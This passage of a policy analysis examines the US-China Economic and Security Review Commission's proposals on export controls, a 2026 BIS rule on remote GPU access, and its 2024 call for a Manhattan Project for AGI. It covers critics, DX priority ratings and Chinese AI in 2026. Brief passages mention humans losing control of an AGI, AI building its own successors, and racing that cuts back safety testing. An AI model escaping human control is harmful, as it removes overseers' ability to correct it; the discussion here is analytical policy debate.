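In the fourth of its report's ten key recommendations, the Commission asks Congress to give BIS more staff and better data, require disclosure of licenses to Congress within 30 days, and create a joint task force on export controls. The request for staff and data closely follows the May hearing, where Kuiken said that "people, money, and technology" should be near the top of any recommendations and that he had the impression BIS still did much of its work on paper. The disclosure proposal is close to Wolf's position, since it would inform Congress without publishing companies' applications. The task force could do some of the evaluation that Wolf and Harrell wanted. The recommendation does not include the envoy they wanted or Cinelli's single lists.

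Congress has adopted part of this. A law signed in August 2025 requires the Commerce Department to report to Congress on license applications involving listed companies in China and other countries under American arms embargoes. The reports are annual, so lawmakers may learn of a sale long after the chips have arrived. Congress also raised BIS's budget for fiscal year 2026.

The government has since acted on remote access too. The House passed a bill on it by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, but the new restrictions came from the executive branch. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, a press release of 15 November 2026, says the rule would stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. "Super intelligence" here refers to the chips and servers that earlier rules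 call advanced computing items.

The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it requires a license for advanced chips used in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The rule also extends license requirements to chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. This closes much of the gap on paper, but suppliers now need to know who will rent the chips and who owns the renter. Wolf had told the Commission that Chinese data laws were making such checks harder.

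The rule addresses a weakness that the commissioners had identified, although nothing shows that their report prompted it. They had wanted a more capable BIS, but according to the bureau's release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

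## The recommendation of a Manhattan Project for AGI

On 19 November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to fund a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It recommended that Congress give the executive branch the authority and money to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also recommended that Congress direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX rating", the higher of two federal priority ratings, to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem".

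The contracts matter because Congress usually provides money one year at a time, but a data center takes years to build and pay off. A company with a long contract can borrow and build knowing that it has a customer.

### How a DX rating works

The ratings come from the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a set of rules under the Defense Production Act of 1950. Most military orders have a DO rating, and the secretary of defense reserves the DX rating for the most urgent programs. A supplier generally has to accept a rated order, and if it can't meet every delivery date, it must fill DX orders first, then DO orders, then ordinary commercial ones.

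Suppose an American supplier can deliver 1,000 AI chips a week. It has promised 3,000 to a cloud company and 1,500 to a military contractor with a DO-rated order, all due in four weeks. It can make only 4,000 by then, so the contractor gets its full order and the cloud company is 500 short. Then a laboratory in the AGI program places a DX-rated order for 3,000 chips, due on the same day. The laboratory gets all 3,000, the contractor gets 1,000, and the cloud company gets none. The contractor receives its last 500 chips half a week late, and the cloud company waits another three weeks for its full order. If the laboratory didn't need its chips until the end of week eight, the supplier could fill the earlier orders first and still deliver to the laboratory on time.

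A DX rating changes who gets chips first but doesn't produce more chips. If the cloud company in the example is also training advanced AI models, the rating would speed up one AI project by slowing another. The rating also loses value as more buyers receive it, because DX orders have equal priority and a supplier fills them by delivery date. The recommendation's phrase "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" could cover almost any chip, cable or cooling unit.

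Another limit is that the rules bind American companies, while Taiwanese factories made most of the best AI chips in 2024. A DX rating could move a customer up an American chip designer's waiting list without giving the designer any more factory time in Taiwan. It might help more with equipment made in the United States, such as some of the transformers and generators that data centers need.

### What the commissioners left open

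The commissioners named no budget, lead agency or timetable. Tong noted in the Reuters article *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that they gave no specific investment strategies. The commissioners also set no safety conditions, such as tests a system must pass before use. The Commission's online list of proposals, *Recommendations*, does include an investigation of safety certificates for Chinese consumer products and medical devices.

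Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios in early February 2025 that the program would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that the commissioners had "sort of left that to the executive branch". He noted that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon program had also relied on contracts with industry. Both did, but in the Manhattan Project the Army was in charge, and the government owned the main plants and the bombs. The commissioners did not say who would own an AGI, or whether "acquiring" one meant building it, buying it or buying access to it, which would make the government little more than a large customer.

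The Commission's definition of AGI exists in two versions. MeriTalk, reporting on the release, quoted it as systems that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". The Commission's web list also has "usurp", but the PDFs of the report have "surpass". The list has no correction notice, and someone most likely corrected the PDFs after the release. The commissioners almost certainly meant "surpass", since a machine can outperform people without taking their place.

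### The proposal and the report's own findings

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had found that the United States was ahead in chips, computing power and AI models, and that China had had only "mixed success" in AI overall. Chapter 3 mentions AGI in the recommendation, but not in the abstract, key findings or introduction.

A country can have good reason to hurry even when it is ahead. In the abstract, the commissioners argued that whoever leads in key technologies, "particularly those with first mover advantages", will tip the balance of power. But to justify a Manhattan Project, they also needed to show that AGI is such a technology, that China might reach it first, and that American companies wouldn't stay ahead without a federal program. The findings don't establish any of these points.

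The chapter's history of Chinese technology policy gives the proposal some support. China built an atomic bomb by 1964 through a national effort called Project 596. Later state programs funded scientists and entrepreneurs credited with a quantum telephone network and, for a time, the world's fastest computer. The commissioners also credited state support with helping some young industries grow enormously. National programs can therefore work, but they are easier to run when engineers know what they are trying to build, as with a bomb or a supercomputer, than when experts disagree about what would count as success.

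### Where the idea came from

Kuiken told Axios that he had "put this idea on the table" with his fellow commissioners. He joined the commission in May 2024, so he presumably proposed it after the February hearing, which would explain why none of the AI witnesses there recommended it.

The source of Kuiken's idea is less clear. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a widely read essay series predicting that the US government would end up running an AGI project, which he compared to the Manhattan Project. The timing fits, but any link between the essays and the recommendation is conjecture, as is the idea that a classified briefing persuaded the commissioners. Kuiken's explanation to Axios didn't depend on secret evidence. He argued that the United States should assume China could surprise it at any time and not wait for the intelligence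 agencies to report that China was further ahead than they had thought.

### Critics and replies

Jacob Helberg defended the recommendation when it came out. He was then also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the US military. Helberg told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI, and that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can shift the global balance of power. Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* summarizes his warning similarly.

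The journalist Garrison Lovely found little evidence in the report of a Chinese race to AGI. The key findings support him, since they describe Chinese work on AI for the economy and the military but no program to build AGI. There was some evidence outside the report, since the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek openly described AGI as his goal in 2024. But Helberg's claim was about China, and one company's ambition doesn't show that the state had a program to build AGI.

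Kuiken's argument about surprise is a partial answer to Lovely, because the absence of evidence is less reassuring when a rival is secretive. DeepSeek soon gave him an example in January 2025, when it surprised many people in Washington by releasing R1, a reasoning model close to the best American ones. But the same argument would justify a crash program in any technology where China might be hiding progress. It is a better argument for improving intelligence on Chinese AI, which Jacob Stokes had asked for in February 2024 and which would cost far less.

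In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang objected for a different reason. They argued that if the United States openly sought a decisive advantage through superintelligent AI, China would act before it succeeded, perhaps first by spying on the project, then by using cyberattacks to spoil its training runs, and finally by threatening its data centers. The United States could do the same to a Chinese project. They expected this threat of mutual sabotage to deter both countries from seeking dominance, and thought a Manhattan Project would put that balance at risk.

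A supporter could fairly reply that American companies are already racing to build such systems, so China has a reason to sabotage them whether or not the government is involved. Government sponsorship would still make a difference, because a system with the Pentagon's highest priority rating is harder for China to treat as a commercial product than a company's new model is. But a government project might have much better security than a company, which would make spying and cyberattacks harder. The recommendation contains nothing about security either.

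Matt Chessen and Craig Martell preferred the Apollo program as a model. Apollo was a civilian program with a public goal and a deadline, and anyone could see whether it had succeeded. Kuiken treated Apollo and the Manhattan Project as examples of the same method, and they have a lot in common as contracting models. But the Manhattan Project was a secret wartime effort to build a weapon, so other countries would draw conclusions about an AGI program's purpose from which name it used. Under either model, AGI would still lack an event like the moon landing that clearly marks success.

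Axios also asked Kuiken about the danger of people losing control of an AGI. He replied that he would rather the US government had the technology than the Chinese government, and that there were "definitely risks along the way". His preference for US control doesn't address the danger Axios raised, because it matters much less which government paid for a system if nobody can control it. A race could also make the problem worse by giving both sides a reason to cut back on testing. Randall Schriver, by then vice chair, said that the lack of regulation didn't concern him "at this point" and that he would worry more about complacency while China surged ahead.

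### Chinese AI in 2026

Evidence from 2026 supports the view that China is a serious competitor, but gives much less support to the claim that its government is racing to AGI. Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese technology policy, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers wanted to use AI throughout the economy, in areas such as manufacturing, health care and scientific research, and were not aiming for AGI. At the same hearing, Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, said that China aimed to overtake the United States in AI by 2030 but that weaknesses in capital, talent and semiconductors were holding it back. The two accounts are compatible, since a country can try to lead in AI without making AGI the goal. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes China's approach partly to constraints on the industry and partly to Beijing's policy.

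The Commission's staff reached a similar conclusion. Ngor Luong testified in February 2024 and later joined the Commission as an analyst. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) repeated the 2024 definition of AGI and contrasted it with the Chinese term often translated as "general AI". Chinese documents use the term for broadly capable systems without requiring them to match human intelligence, and policy focuses on uses such as raising factory productivity. Translation can therefore make a Chinese plan for better industrial software look like a plan for AGI.

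Luong described a narrow American lead in models despite a large lead in resources. Four American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI-related capital investments in 2025, while China's main cloud providers spent less than $40 billion, although another estimate put China's total at up to $98 billion. The largest American training run in her comparison, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 33 times as much computing as the run for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Yet in January 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 scored the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on one combined performance index, at a quarter of the price.

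One index can miss important differences, and Chan still put the best Chinese models several months or more behind the American frontier. In November, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as close to the frontier. It also found that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models. A developer can do this, for instance, by putting many questions to a stronger model and training its own model on the answers. If this finding is right, a faster American program would give Chinese developers better models to copy, unless American companies could stop the extraction.

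A stronger argument for racing in 2026 comes from recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* says that models could not yet build their successors without human help, but that they might be close to doing so. It says the main question is whether reaching that point would give the leader a decisive advantage or have gradual effects. If the advantage is decisive, a lead of a few months could matter enormously, which would make Helberg's first-mover argument much stronger. If progress is gradual, China could keep following closely behind.

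A lead in computing power would matter most in the first case, and Rhodium estimated how it might change. If Washington took a transactional approach and let Chinese companies rent computing power through American cloud providers, the US lead would peak in 2027 at seven times China's computing power, then fall to five or three times by 2030, depending on Chinese chip production. With strict enforcement of export controls, the ratio would reach 12 in 2027, then either rise to 17 or fall to five by 2030. These scenarios differ in export policy and Chinese chip production, neither of which depends on a federal AGI program.

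Beijing may also be starting to treat its best models as strategic assets. A November bulletin on the USCC's *All Announcements* page reported that China had proposed rules to restrict exports of frontier AI models. This would be a notable change, since Chinese companies have given away so many models, but the proposal isn't evidence of a Chinese Manhattan Project.

### What became of the proposal

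As of early December 2026, there was no publicly known law creating the program, appropriation for it or DX rating for AI equipment. Congress took a much smaller step in the defense act of December 2025, which required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI.

Private spending also made the proposal look less necessary. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or very roughly $30 billion in today's money. The four American companies in Luong's comparison invested more than ten times that amount in 2025 alone. Government could still help with power supplies, security and permits, but it was hard to argue that AI developers needed federal money on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

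The closest thing to the proposal is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, but it does not set AGI as a goal. It directs the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data, train AI models for science, and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate research. Unlike the commissioners' proposal, it names a lead agency and sets deadlines. The department had 60 days to identify at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to demonstrate the system on at least one. The order does not give any equipment a DX rating, and it depends on Congress for money.

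The Commission's own priorities changed as well. AI had topped its list in 2024, but USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) begins with a proposal to combine the main export control and sanctions offices in a single body. When the Commission described a technology race in 2025, it focused mostly on quantum computing. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) quotes the commissioners' warning about "whoever leads in quantum (and artificial intelligence)".

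In 2026, Kuiken, by then vice chair, talked more about using AI than about reaching AGI first. In March, he told Reuters that there was "a bit of a deployment gap" between the United States and China in embodied AI, meaning AI in robots and other machines, according to The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*. In August, the Commission published a report on how China uses data as an economic asset. Kuiken told Reuters that a national data strategy was the Commission's most important recommendation, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026). He may have meant the most important in that report, but his emphasis had still changed since he proposed the AGI program.

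The Commission released its next annual report on 18 November 2026. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has one chapter on data and another on China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to models. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) reports 30 recommendations, ten of them key. The AI proposals it describes include independent security assessments and time-limited authorizations for Chinese open-weight models in sensitive uses, such as critical infrastructure. The commissioners also proposed a "US data initiative" to coordinate how the federal government manages data. Radio Free Asia's summary does not mention an AGI program. The Commission seems to have stopped prioritizing the idea without publicly rejecting it.

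One of the 2026 proposals addresses the same shortage as the DX rating. The commissioners wanted companies selling advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales would not use up manufacturing capacity the United States needed, including for high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. This would put American customers in general ahead of Chinese ones, whereas the DX rating would have put a government project ahead of American commercial customers. The new proposal also would not require anyone to decide what counts as AGI.
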